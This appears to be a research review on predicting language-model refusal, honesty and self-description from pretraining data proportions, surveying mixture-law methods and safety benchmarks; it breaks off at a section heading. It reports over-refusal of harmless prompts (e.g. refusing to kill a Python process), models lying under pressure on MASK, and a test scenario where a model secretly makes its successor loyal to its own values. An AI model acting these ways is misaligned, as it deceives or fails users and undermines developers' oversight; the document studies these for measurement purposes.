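# Predicting refusal, honesty and other model behaviour from pretraining data proportions

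## Pretraining mixtures, loss and behavioural outcomes

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage in building a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer feeds the network hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next one. The text comes from sources such as web pages, forum threads, books and computer code, and the developer chooses how much of each to use. That choice affects what the model can do, and it may also affect the model's behaviour, including how often it refuses requests, whether it says what it believes and how it describes itself. Developers already have methods that use the proportions of the training data to forecast how well a model will predict text, but it is much less clear that the same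 methods could forecast its behaviour.

In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) write the mixture proportions as non-negative weights $k = (k_1, \dots, k_n)$, one per source, that sum to one. A weight of 0.05 for forums means that about 5% of the training tokens come from forums. The best mixture is usually defined as the one that gives the lowest validation loss.

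To compute validation loss, the developer keeps some text out of training and averages the negative log probability that the model gives to each token of it:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 (with natural logarithms) gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as if there were about seven equally likely options. Different models split text into tokens differently, so comparisons between them often use bits per byte instead, which is the negative log probability (base 2) of a text divided by its length in bytes.

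Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture would cost far too much, so developers use proxy models, which have a similar architecture but far fewer parameters. They train a set of proxy models, called a swarm, each on a different mixture. They then use the results to estimate a mixture fit, a function that predicts loss from the mixture's proportions. RegMix and the "data mixing laws" are two methods of this kind. The proxy models only approximate how the full-size model would respond, and Chen and colleagues treat some bias from this as unavoidable.

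### From 5% forum text to 15%

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 60% web pages, 20% code, 10% books, 5% reference works and 5% forum threads. Someone proposes raising the forum share to 15%. With that change, how often would the finished model refuse harmful requests?

The proposal to add ten percentage points of forum text is incomplete because it doesn't specify which other sources shrink. If they all shrink in proportion, web pages fall to about 54% of the mixture and code to about 18%. If only code shrinks, it falls to 10%. These two mixtures may produce different refusal rates, since any effect of adding forum text is the effect of replacing other text with it.

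With a function fitted to predict loss from mixture proportions, the developer could compare both candidate mixtures in seconds. Doing the same for refusal would require a function that predicts a refusal rate. No one appears to have published such a function for refusal, honesty or self-description, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments with a handful of mixtures, or from models that differ in much else besides their data. Chen and colleagues suggest in passing that a mixture heavy in narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder, but they give no measurement of this effect.

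A finished model has usually been through several stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Many developers follow it with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data, and then with post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI systems changes how a model later acts, using models that went through a small version of the whole sequence. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, then 50 billion tokens of longer documents and higher-quality text in midtraining. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations (2.15 million here). Direct preference optimisation came next, in which the model learns from pairs of answers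 to favour the better one (270,000 pairs). About 176,000 of these post-training examples concerned safety, largely misuse such as dangerous or toxic requests. The forum share of the pretraining data can affect the finished model's refusals only through the base model, which all of this later training then modifies.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is how often it does something it could also leave undone. A model that solves 70% of a set of mathematics problems probably can't solve the other 30%. But if it refuses 70% of harmful requests, it could usually have refused the other 30% too, so the score reflects a propensity.

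Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, consider separating capabilities from propensities essential to managing AI risk, and complain that developers sometimes present capability gains as safety gains. The separation also matters for mixture fits. Predicting text well requires knowledge and some reasoning, so capabilities can be expected to improve as loss falls. The same reasoning doesn't apply to propensities, because a model with lower loss is better at imitating both a careful professional and a rude forum poster, and the lower loss doesn't determine which one it will imitate when it answers a user.

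### Refusal

A refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. It has to be measured on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly available assistant models, counting refusals of harmless prompts and answers that gave harmful help on harmful prompts. The two rates had almost no correlation across the models (r = −0.032). Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one test set and still gave harmful help on 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. When a user asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), Llama-2 declined, saying it could not help to harm any living being.

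Frontier models show the same gap. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 biology research prompts in 47 matched sets of three, and the prompts in a set differ only in their level of biological risk. Nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for harmless prompts range from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6) on the benchmark's results page. The developer with the forum threads therefore needs at least two numbers, one for dangerous prompts and one for harmless ones, and may need a separate fit for each.

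Measuring refusal also requires a way to decide which answers are refusals. A simple method is string matching, in which a script checks whether the answer opens with a phrase like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", but this misses refusals in unusual wording. The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the prompt and the answer and assigns a label. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different companies and three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.990) but rather poorly on harmful compliance (0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11%, the other at 1.12%. Refusal of harmless prompts is clearly easier to measure, which helps when fitting a function to it.

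Refusal depends heavily on what the developer wants, and it is not the same as safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse unsafe requests but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give whatever help it safely can. It also includes a controlled pair of models that share a pretraining corpus and differ only in this part of their safety training, so the pretraining mixture cannot explain any difference in how often they refuse. A forecast for the forum question therefore has to specify the post-training recipe and hold it fixed.

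### Honesty

Honesty is a match between what a model states and what it believes. Accuracy is a match between what it believes and the facts. "Belief" is a contentious word to use of a language model, and Ren and colleagues give it a narrow meaning: the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. Their benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test of one example goes like this:

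1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. Neutral questions about the same fact, repeated three times, establish the belief. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check it further.
3. A judge model reduces each answer to a value for the proposition, and a program compares the statement with the belief.

A mismatch counts as a lie, but evasive answers and cases where the model shows no consistent belief do not. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Among ten well-known models of early 2025, lies ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Other researchers skip the separate belief questions and have a judge read the whole conversation. The judge's instructions in *Did you lie?* (2026) also exclude sincere errors and evasions, and under them a true statement can count as a lie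 if the assistant believed it to be false.

Older benchmarks with similar names measure accuracy rather than honesty. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the worst. Ren and colleagues note that even larger models have since reversed that trend. A model that repeats a misconception it learned from forum threads is inaccurate but, by the MASK definition, honest. More forum text in pretraining could therefore lower a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its honesty.

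Across 27 models tested on MASK, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.873) while honesty fell (−0.599). Part of the apparent decline in honesty could come from small models having too few stable beliefs to contradict. A model without consistent beliefs cannot be scored as lying, and the same paper shows that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. Running MASK on small proxy models would raise the same problem, since a near-perfect honesty score might only reflect a lack of consistent beliefs.

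Researchers also dispute whether the pressure prompts elicit lies at all. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its own ramrod posture, as in a short story, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this is any more deceptive than an actor's lines. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer models rated most of them unconvincing. Ren and colleagues, however, followed up GPT-4o's statements with a question that took it out of its role, and its answers about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of cases. That is decent evidence that the model can identify the statement as false, but it doesn't settle whether the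 statement was a lie or a performance.

### Self-description

Self-description covers a model's answers about its identity, its traits and its likely conduct. String matching is often enough to score answers about identity. Smith and colleagues told Gemini models to stop role-playing and describe themselves, then counted the answers that contained the word "Google"; a judge model gave nearly identical results. When an earlier instruction plainly stated that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning, but it did not when the instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues think the plain statement changes what the model believes about itself, in which case the wrong answer is not a lie.

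Researchers measure a model's traits with personality questionnaires. Tice and colleagues used TRAIT, which covers the Big Five personality traits and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each question has four options, two of which indicate a high level of the trait, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks one of those two.

The main evaluation by Tice and colleagues tests conduct with 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In a typical scenario, the model must design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned action. This measures how the model predicts an AI assistant would act, and the same model might act differently with real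 tools in a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their metrics as reflecting "propensities rather than execution".

Models' open-ended answers about themselves can be very odd. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such cases by arguing that a model playing an assistant draws on the human characters in its pretraining data. If this is right, the share of forum text in that data could plausibly affect how a model describes itself, because people often talk about themselves in forum threads.

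### Testing base models

Post-training every model in a swarm adds cost and another source of variation, so a developer would rather measure behaviour on base models directly. But a base model has no fixed assistant role. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A researcher can get a rough assistant from a base model by formatting the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, perhaps with some sample exchanges first. Anthropic calls the result "pure roleplay" in the short version of this theory, the *persona selection model*. This method measures what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on once a prompt has given it a persona.

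Base models refuse some harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests in dialogue form and scored the answers by string matching. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for the base models it covers.

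The choice of prompt can outweigh these differences. According to a comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were statements that it did not understand. Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on the exact rates. Comparing mixtures under one fixed prompt could still be informative, but a developer would want to check that the mixtures rank the same under other prompts.

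Honesty is even harder to apply to base models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance that its default assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A base model lacks that persona, so in this sense it has no default belief until a prompt supplies one. Some tests avoid the assistant role. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses text-completion attacks, which succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary base model and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time on two models with safety reflections in their pretraining. This is a sensible test for a base model, but it measures how often the model produces harmful continuations, not how often it refuses.

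Small models often produce poor free text, which gives a judge little to assess. Pythia's answers were frequently nonsense, and LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction. Tice and colleagues therefore gave their models two actions to choose between. More realistic tests would need tool use and reasoning over long contexts, which 6.9-billion-parameter models lack, and because each run took roughly 20,000 GPU hours, the team preferred training several weak models to training one strong one. They included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to teach the models the format. Wording and option order can sway the answer, so they also averaged over eight versions of each question (four wordings, each with the options in both orders).

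On two-choice questions, a model that cannot follow the question picks at random and scores about 50%. The baseline model in *Alignment Pretraining* chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on one set of questions, but that figure alone does not show whether the model had a real tendency to choose such actions or was often guessing.

Even with the prompt, the scoring rule and the post-training all fixed, the forum question is still hard to answer. With 100 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and variation between training runs adds to that. Refusal is also a yes-or-no event, so a mixture can shift the underlying probabilities a long way without changing the number of refusals, and then change it abruptly. Finally, perplexity is only weakly related to refusal, because validation loss averages over a great many tokens and the few that decide between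 "Sure" and "I can't" barely affect it.

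## Regressions that predict loss from a mixture

Loss is much easier to forecast from a mixture than refusal, and some developers already do it for the models they release. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, reduce most of the methods to three steps:

1. Train a swarm and measure an outcome for each proxy model.
2. Fit a function from the mixture proportions to that outcome.
3. Search that function for the mixture with the best predicted outcome, and train the full-size model on it.

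Very little of this is specific to language models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) matches the procedure, part by part, to the mixture experiments of classical statistics, in which an experimenter varies the proportions of a blend, such as a fuel or an alloy, measures a property of each sample and fits a "response surface" to the results. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats training and scoring together as a black box that takes mixture weights as input and returns a number.

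### The data mixing law

The function in the second step needs a shape. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for one by starting with only two sources: code from GitHub, and a collection of web pages called Pile-CC. Both belong to the Pile, a public dataset with 22 sources. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25% code to 75% code, and measured the loss on each source separately. After they subtracted a constant from the losses and took logarithms, the results lay close to a straight line when plotted against the source's share. With more than two sources, a weighted sum of all the shares takes the place of the single share:

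$$L = c + k\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_j r_j\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the validation loss on one kind of text, $M$ is the number of sources and $r_j$ is the share of source $j$. The other symbols are fitted coefficients, and each kind of text has its own set. The constant $c$ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. The coefficient $k$, which stood for a share earlier, is normally positive here and sets the size of the part that the mixture does affect. Each $t_j$ describes how source $j$ affects the loss, and a negative value means that more of the source lowers it.

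In an invented example where only one source matters, with $c = 2$, $k = 1$ and $t = -1.5$, the loss at a share of 10% is $2 + e^{-0.15}$, or 2.86. It falls to 2.64 at 30% and 2.41 at 60%. Going from 10% to 30% lowers the loss by about 0.22, and going from 30% to 60% lowers it by about 0.23, so each additional percentage point helps a little less than the one before. At 100% the loss would still be 2.22.

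The formula also handles the replacement problem in the forum question. Suppose the developer wants to predict the loss on held-out forum threads, and the fit gives $c = 2$, $k = 2$ and coefficients (again invented) of −3 for forum text, −1 for web pages, −0.5 each for books and reference works, and 0 for code. The original mixture, with 5% forum text, has a predicted loss of 2.88. Raising forum text to 15% lowers the predicted loss to 2.70 if everything else shrinks in proportion, and to 2.65 if only code shrinks, because code's coefficient is 0 and reducing it doesn't raise the predicted loss.

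Moving some share from one source to another changes the sum by the amount moved times the difference between the two coefficients. Only these differences are informative. Because the shares add up to one, adding the same number to every $t_j$ multiplies the exponential by a constant, which $k$ can absorb. So more forum text would help only if its coefficient is lower than the coefficients of whatever it replaces, and a negative coefficient alone doesn't show this.

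Ye and colleagues preferred an exponential to a power law, the usual form for laws that relate loss to model size, because a power law in the share would go to infinity as the share approached zero. Real losses stay fairly low there, since a model that never saw a forum thread in training can still learn a lot about them from web pages. The team compared four formulas on mixtures of code, web text and books, fitting each to 24 mixtures and testing it on eight others. The formula above missed the loss on web text by 0.008 on average and the loss on code by 0.037. Guessing the midpoint of the observed range would have missed by 0.10 on web text and 0.88 on code. A formula with a separate exponential for each source did about as well, but it has $2M + 1$ coefficients instead of $M + 2$.

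A single exponential always favours an extreme mixture, because the source with the lowest coefficient keeps lowering the loss all the way to 100%. A balanced mixture can be best only when the developer adds up the losses on several kinds of text, since a source may lower the loss on one and raise it on another. On the Pile, Ye and colleagues found that dialogue lowered the loss on internet text while code and mathematics raised the loss on prose, although most pairs of categories barely affected each other. If someone fitted this formula to a refusal rate alone, it could not represent refusals that became more common as forum text rose to 10% and less common beyond that.

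The coefficients hold only for one model size and one amount of training. To avoid fitting them at full size, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures. They extrapolated each mixture's loss to a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, then fitted the mixing law to these losses. The mixture they chose this way matched the final performance of the default mixture after 73% of the training steps. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) counts the extra runs at several sizes as a drawback. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put model size, token count and source shares into one formula instead.

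### RegMix

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is simpler because it skips the extrapolation. It assumes "rank invariance", meaning that if one mixture produces a better tiny model than another, it will also produce a better large model. Under this assumption, the predicted losses can be wrong by any amount as long as they put the mixtures in the right order.

The team trained 512 models of one million parameters on one billion tokens each, using the 17 sources of the Pile that were still available. Together, the models took about 2% of the compute for a single model of one billion parameters. The team drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. They centred it on the actual sizes of the sources, so that a very small source would rarely get a large share. They also varied how concentrated it was, so that some mixtures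 came almost entirely from a few sources and others were more even.

They then fitted two kinds of function to predict the validation loss on Pile-CC. In linear regression, each additional percentage point of a source changes the predicted loss by a fixed amount. LightGBM, a standard machine-learning program, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the mixtures by thresholds, such as whether the web share exceeds 30%, so LightGBM can represent curves and interactions between sources.

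To test the two functions, the team trained 256 more models at each of the two smaller sizes and 64 at the largest, all on mixtures not used in the fit. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss, on a scale where 100 means the predicted order is exactly right.

| Size of the tested models | Training tokens | Linear regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 1 billion | 90.08 | 98.45 |
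| 60 million parameters | 1 billion | 89.26 | 98.64 |
| 1 billion parameters | 25 billion | 88.01 | 97.12 |

A correlation of 97.12% is impressive given that the tested models are a thousand times larger than those used to fit the regression. Liu and colleagues also found that, for the same total compute, training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each. This approach works well for predicting loss but is hard to apply to behaviours such as refusal, because a model with one million parameters can hardly follow instructions, let alone refuse them.

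The third step, predicting the loss for a million candidate mixtures, took less than ten seconds on a processor. The team averaged the 100 best candidates and trained a billion-parameter model on the result, which scored an average of 47.3 on 14 benchmarks. The Pile's own hand-picked proportions scored 45.1. But a model trained only on Pile-CC scored 46.8, so the much simpler choice of using a single source achieved most of the gain.

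Two decisions made the task easier. The team predicted the loss on one web source, which they chose because it tracked benchmark scores better than the loss on any other source. They also left out benchmarks whose scores varied a lot, such as RTE, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Both decisions are sensible in a paper about capabilities, but a refusal rate from a hundred prompts is probably more like the benchmarks they dropped than the loss they fitted.

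Even among the benchmarks they kept, the mixture affected some scores much more than others. Across 64 models with one billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures, scores on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, ranged from 18.9 to 33.5. Scores on Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, ranged only from 32.4 to 33.9. A function fitted to Social IQA would have 1.5 points of variation to explain, and some of that would be chance.

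*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one of several successors to RegMix, records the loss at several points during each proxy run and uses it to change the mixture partway through training. With 128 proxy models, it achieved a slightly better benchmark average than RegMix did with 512. It still targets only the loss on Pile-CC, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Testing the formula

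*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a formula may fit the losses well and still recommend a poor mixture. The paper calls the exponential formula "log-linear", because the logarithm of $L - c$ is linear in the shares. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested it on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a dataset of web pages, code, books and other text. Three combinations had two sources, two had three, and one had all seven. For each combination, they trained models of 160 million parameters on between nine and 40 mixtures. The formula explained nearly all of the variation in loss, with an average $R^2$ of 0.991. This is strong support for the shape of the curve, although the coefficients were fitted to the same losses used to measure the fit, which is a less demanding test than predicting the losses of unseen mixtures.

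The same team then used the formula to choose mixtures, fitting it on up to ten training runs, and compared the results with giving every source an equal share. The fitted mixtures did better on four of the six combinations and worse on two. The worst result was on the full set of seven sources, where equal shares gave a test perplexity of 26.4 and the fitted mixture was 1.6 points worse. Ten runs are very few for seven sources, and Chen, Hu and colleagues suspect that a larger budget would have fixed the problem. When all the fitting runs together had only half the steps of one normal training run, perplexity on the seven sources rose to 37.7, so mixtures that look good early in training can evidently be bad choices for a full run.

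This last result counts against a strong version of rank invariance. Ye and colleagues also say that the ranking of mixtures can change with model size and training length, and a method called AutoScale models how the best mixture shifts as the token budget grows. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* compares AutoScale with RegMix's stable rankings and concludes that neither is guaranteed to transfer beyond the models and data it was tested on. That seems right, since RegMix found stable rankings for one loss on one dataset. A developer who wanted to use small models to forecast refusal would have to establish rank invariance for refusal separately.

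### Olmix

Olmix is a better guide to current practice, because the Allen Institute for AI developed it while building Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues noticed that existing methods differed on almost every design choice, rarely with a justification, so they tested the main choices separately. In most of their experiments, they divided a large web dataset into 24 topics and used proxy models with 30 million parameters to choose mixtures for models with one billion parameters.

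Their target is closer to performance than general validation loss is. For 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, they computed the bits per byte that a model assigns to the correct answer. In question answering this is the text of the answer, and in mathematics and code it is a solution written by a person. A proxy model that would almost never produce the right solution still gives it some probability, and better mixtures raise that probability. The same calculation on the text of a refusal could stand in for a refusal rate.

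For each task $i$ they fitted a separate log-linear function of the proportions $p$:

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{ij}\, p_j\Big)$$

This is the data mixing law without the redundant $k$, with $A_{ij}$ in place of $t_j$ and $m$ sources. The search then minimises the average of the 52 predictions. Fitting a single function directly to the average led to a slightly worse billion-parameter model (0.774 bits per byte against 0.765), even though averaging removes noise. Different tasks depend on the mixture in different ways, and a single curve averages over those differences. This is a further reason to fit refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately.

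Chen, Murray and colleagues varied the number of sources, $m$, from 6 to 24 and found that the number of proxy models needed grew linearly with $m$, with little improvement beyond $3(m + 1)$ runs. Earlier work had assumed that it would grow with $m^2$, because any two sources might interact. The formula gives 75 runs for 24 topics and 18 for the five sources in the forum question. These figures are for predicting bits per byte, and a noisier target would need more runs.

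The size of the swarm also affects which function fits best, which may explain why earlier teams disagreed. With 75 or more runs, the log-linear function predicted unseen mixtures best, reaching a correlation of 0.80 at 118 runs, while LightGBM still didn't have enough data to fit well. Liu and colleagues' preference for LightGBM is consistent with this, since they had 512 runs and compared it only with plain linear regression. Swarms for behaviour would probably favour the log-linear function, because each model has to be large enough to test, which would keep the swarms small.

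The two papers appear to conflict on how large the proxy models need to be. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared how the two sizes ranked them. The rank correlation was 0.73 for models of one million parameters but over 0.89 for models of 15 million or more. They conclude that models as small as RegMix recommends are unreliable. But they add in a footnote that the "1M" model in RegMix's public code is closer to 15 million parameters, which would remove most of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues got almost identical benchmark averages with proxies of one million and 120 million parameters, but they built on RegMix, so their smallest model may also be larger than its label. The targets also differ, and a model big enough to rank mixtures by their loss on web pages may be too small to rank them by performance on code or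 mathematics.

The last step is to search for the best mixture, but the mixture with the lowest predicted bits per byte did not produce the best large model. A search over an imperfect function tends to find mixtures whose loss the function underestimates. Chen, Murray and colleagues got better results when they added a penalty for departing from the natural proportions of the data, and RegMix's average over the top 100 candidates probably helps for the same reason. The Olmix team also had to limit how often the model saw each file, and capped it at four times. Without a cap, if code makes up 5% of the available text but 40% of the chosen mixture, the developer may have to show the model every file eight times.

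Fewer proxy runs are needed when only part of the data changes. In a simulation of a real project, the team changed the set of sources five times. Each time they treated the unaffected sources as a single block with fixed relative proportions, and fitted only the size of that block and the shares of the affected sources. This took 216 proxy runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement. In the forum question, the other sources form such a block if they all shrink in proportion. There are then only two components, forum text and everything else, so nine runs should be enough under the $3(m + 1)$ rule. Finding out what happens if only code shrinks would take more runs.

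The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an approach that needs even less compute, in which the developer trains one model on each source and takes a weighted average of the models' predictions to approximate a model trained on the mixture. MixMin and Mixtures of Data Experts both work this way. The approximation is exact only under idealised conditions, and it is easiest to trust for loss, which depends only on next-token probabilities. A refusal also depends on how a model interprets a request, and there is less reason to expect averaging to reproduce that interpretation when each model has seen only one kind of text.

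### What makes loss a good target

These methods work well in large part because of how loss behaves. Loss is an average over very many tokens, so a few odd predictions hardly move it. It is also continuous, so if a mixture makes the right word slightly more probable, the loss falls slightly, even when the model's most likely word stays the same. And loss can be measured for any model, even one too weak to give a meaningful refusal rate or MASK honesty score.

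Loss also changes smoothly with the shares, and Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, have a theory of why. They picture a model as having room for a limited number of skills, which it learns in order of how often they come up in training. All sources share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has a long tail of rare ones of its own. If the model learns the skills of source $i$ down to rank $x_i$ and no further, the remaining loss on that source is

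$$L_i = c_i\, x_i^{-b_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of an unlearned skill and $b_i$ depends on how quickly the skills become rarer. Raising the share of forum text makes its rare skills come up more often. The model then learns more of them, and because its capacity is limited, it learns fewer of the rare skills that only code requires. The loss on forum text falls and the loss on code rises. Both change gradually, because the tail contains a great many skills and each one contributes very little.

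Dai and Zheng also account for a second effect, the error that remains on skills the model has seen only a few times, which means harder sources should get a larger share. A version of the theory that includes both effects fits measured losses better than the earlier formulas, with fewer coefficients. The theory is simplified, since real sources also share some of their rare skills, but in simulations the fit stayed accurate when up to 40% of the tail overlapped.

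Refusal probably doesn't work like this. Whether a model refuses may depend on a handful of learned patterns, such as what an assistant is and which requests it turns down, with no long tail of other patterns to smooth out the effect of a change in the mixture. Even for capabilities, Dai and Zheng caution that it is not obvious how to predict task performance from a predicted loss.

The regression needs only a table with one row per model, the mixture proportions in most of the columns and the number to predict in the last. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that this number can be a benchmark score instead of a loss. A developer could enter refusal rates, and the same software would return a function and a recommended mixture without warning of any problem. It is still an open question whether refusal rates, measured on models small enough to train by the dozen, depend on the mixture strongly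 enough to be distinguished from chance.

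## Observational evidence on whether loss tracks benchmark and safety scores

If a model's refusal rate depended only on its validation loss, a developer wouldn't need to fit refusal rates to the mixture. Existing methods would predict the loss for a mixture with 15% forum text, and a second function would convert that loss into a refusal rate. The second function would be fairly easy to estimate, since anyone can measure loss and refusals on the many models that already exist. Several teams have tried this two-step method for benchmark accuracy, and a few studies make it possible to check it for safety scores.

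### Two-step fits for accuracy

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* contains a complete version of the route. The first function relates accuracy on a benchmark $b$ to validation loss:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_b = C_b + \frac{A_b}{1 + \exp(\mathbf{k}_b^{\top}\mathbf{L} + B_b)}$$

Here $\mathbf{L}$ is a list of losses on many validation sets, $\mathbf{k}_b$ holds one fitted weight for each, and $\mathbf{k}_b^{\top}\mathbf{L}$ is the weighted sum of the losses. $C_b$ is the lowest accuracy the curve allows, $A_b$ is the range above it, and $B_b$ shifts the curve sideways. The curve is S-shaped, so the same improvement in loss can raise accuracy a lot or hardly at all. On an invented four-option benchmark with $C_b = 0.25$ and $A_b = 0.75$, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2 raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to 0 raises it by about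 17.

The second function predicts the weighted sum from the mixture and the model size $M$:

$$\mathbf{k}_b^{\top}\mathbf{L} = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{s_i^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}$$

The team assumes that every source blends a few hidden components, such as factual recall and reasoning. The share of component $i$ in the whole mixture is $s_i$, and the other symbols are fitted coefficients. Combining the two functions gives a predicted accuracy for any mixture at any size.

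The team fitted the law on models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion. That model had a weighted average of 0.532 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.496 for a mixture designed by hand and 0.519 for one chosen with Ye and colleagues' data mixing law. So this approach can work, at least for the knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code that these benchmarks test, but none of them is a safety benchmark.

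It would be harder to do the same for refusal. An accurate first function required more than 200 validation sets, and so more than 200 weights per benchmark. The team could fit that many weights because a single training run produces many checkpoints (saved copies of the model), each with its own losses and accuracy. But capabilities are easy to relate to loss because almost all of them improve as it falls during a run. There is no particular reason to expect a base model's refusal rate to rise or fall steadily during training, so checkpoints from a few runs might be little help in predicting the effect of a different mixture.

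Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, fitted their function without training a swarm. They collected 52 openly available models with documented mixtures, from 70 million to 20 billion parameters, and added the source shares to a standard scaling law:

$$L_j = L_{\infty,j} + A_j N^{-\alpha_j} + B_j d^{-\beta_j}\prod_k (u_k d)^{-\gamma_{jk}u_k}$$

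$L_j$ is the loss on benchmark $j$, $N$ the number of parameters, $d$ the number of training tokens and $u_k$ the share of source $k$. Without the final product, this is the usual law, in which all tokens count the same. A positive $\gamma_{jk}$ means that tokens from source $k$ reduce the loss on benchmark $j$ faster than the usual law predicts.

Adding the shares to the usual law greatly improved its predictions on programming benchmarks. In cross-validation, $R^2$ rose from 0.41 to 0.92 on HumanEval and from 0.20 to 0.88 on MBPP. In one set of runs, the exponent on the number of tokens for HumanEval was 0.45 with a full mixture and 0.18 without code, which may explain the improvement. With these exponents, doubling the data would cut the part of the loss that depends on data by about 27% with the full mixture and 12% without code.

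Hamidieh and colleagues describe their coefficients as associations because they come mostly from models that other people had trained for other reasons. On HumanEval, the coefficient for mathematics (1.34) is almost three times the one for code (0.47). Mathematics is unlikely to help programming that much more than code does. The effects of different sources are hard to separate because the available mixtures vary in only a few independent ways. The team also trained new models on mixtures that the law predicted would be best and worst, and these models ranked as predicted.

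The outcome in this study is also closer to loss than to behaviour, since on open-ended tasks it is the bits per byte of the correct answer. Some of the 52 models come from a suite of controlled runs that includes a version trained without Reddit, which is close to the forum question. But none of the 11 benchmarks measures refusal or honesty.

### Tasks where accuracy doesn't follow loss

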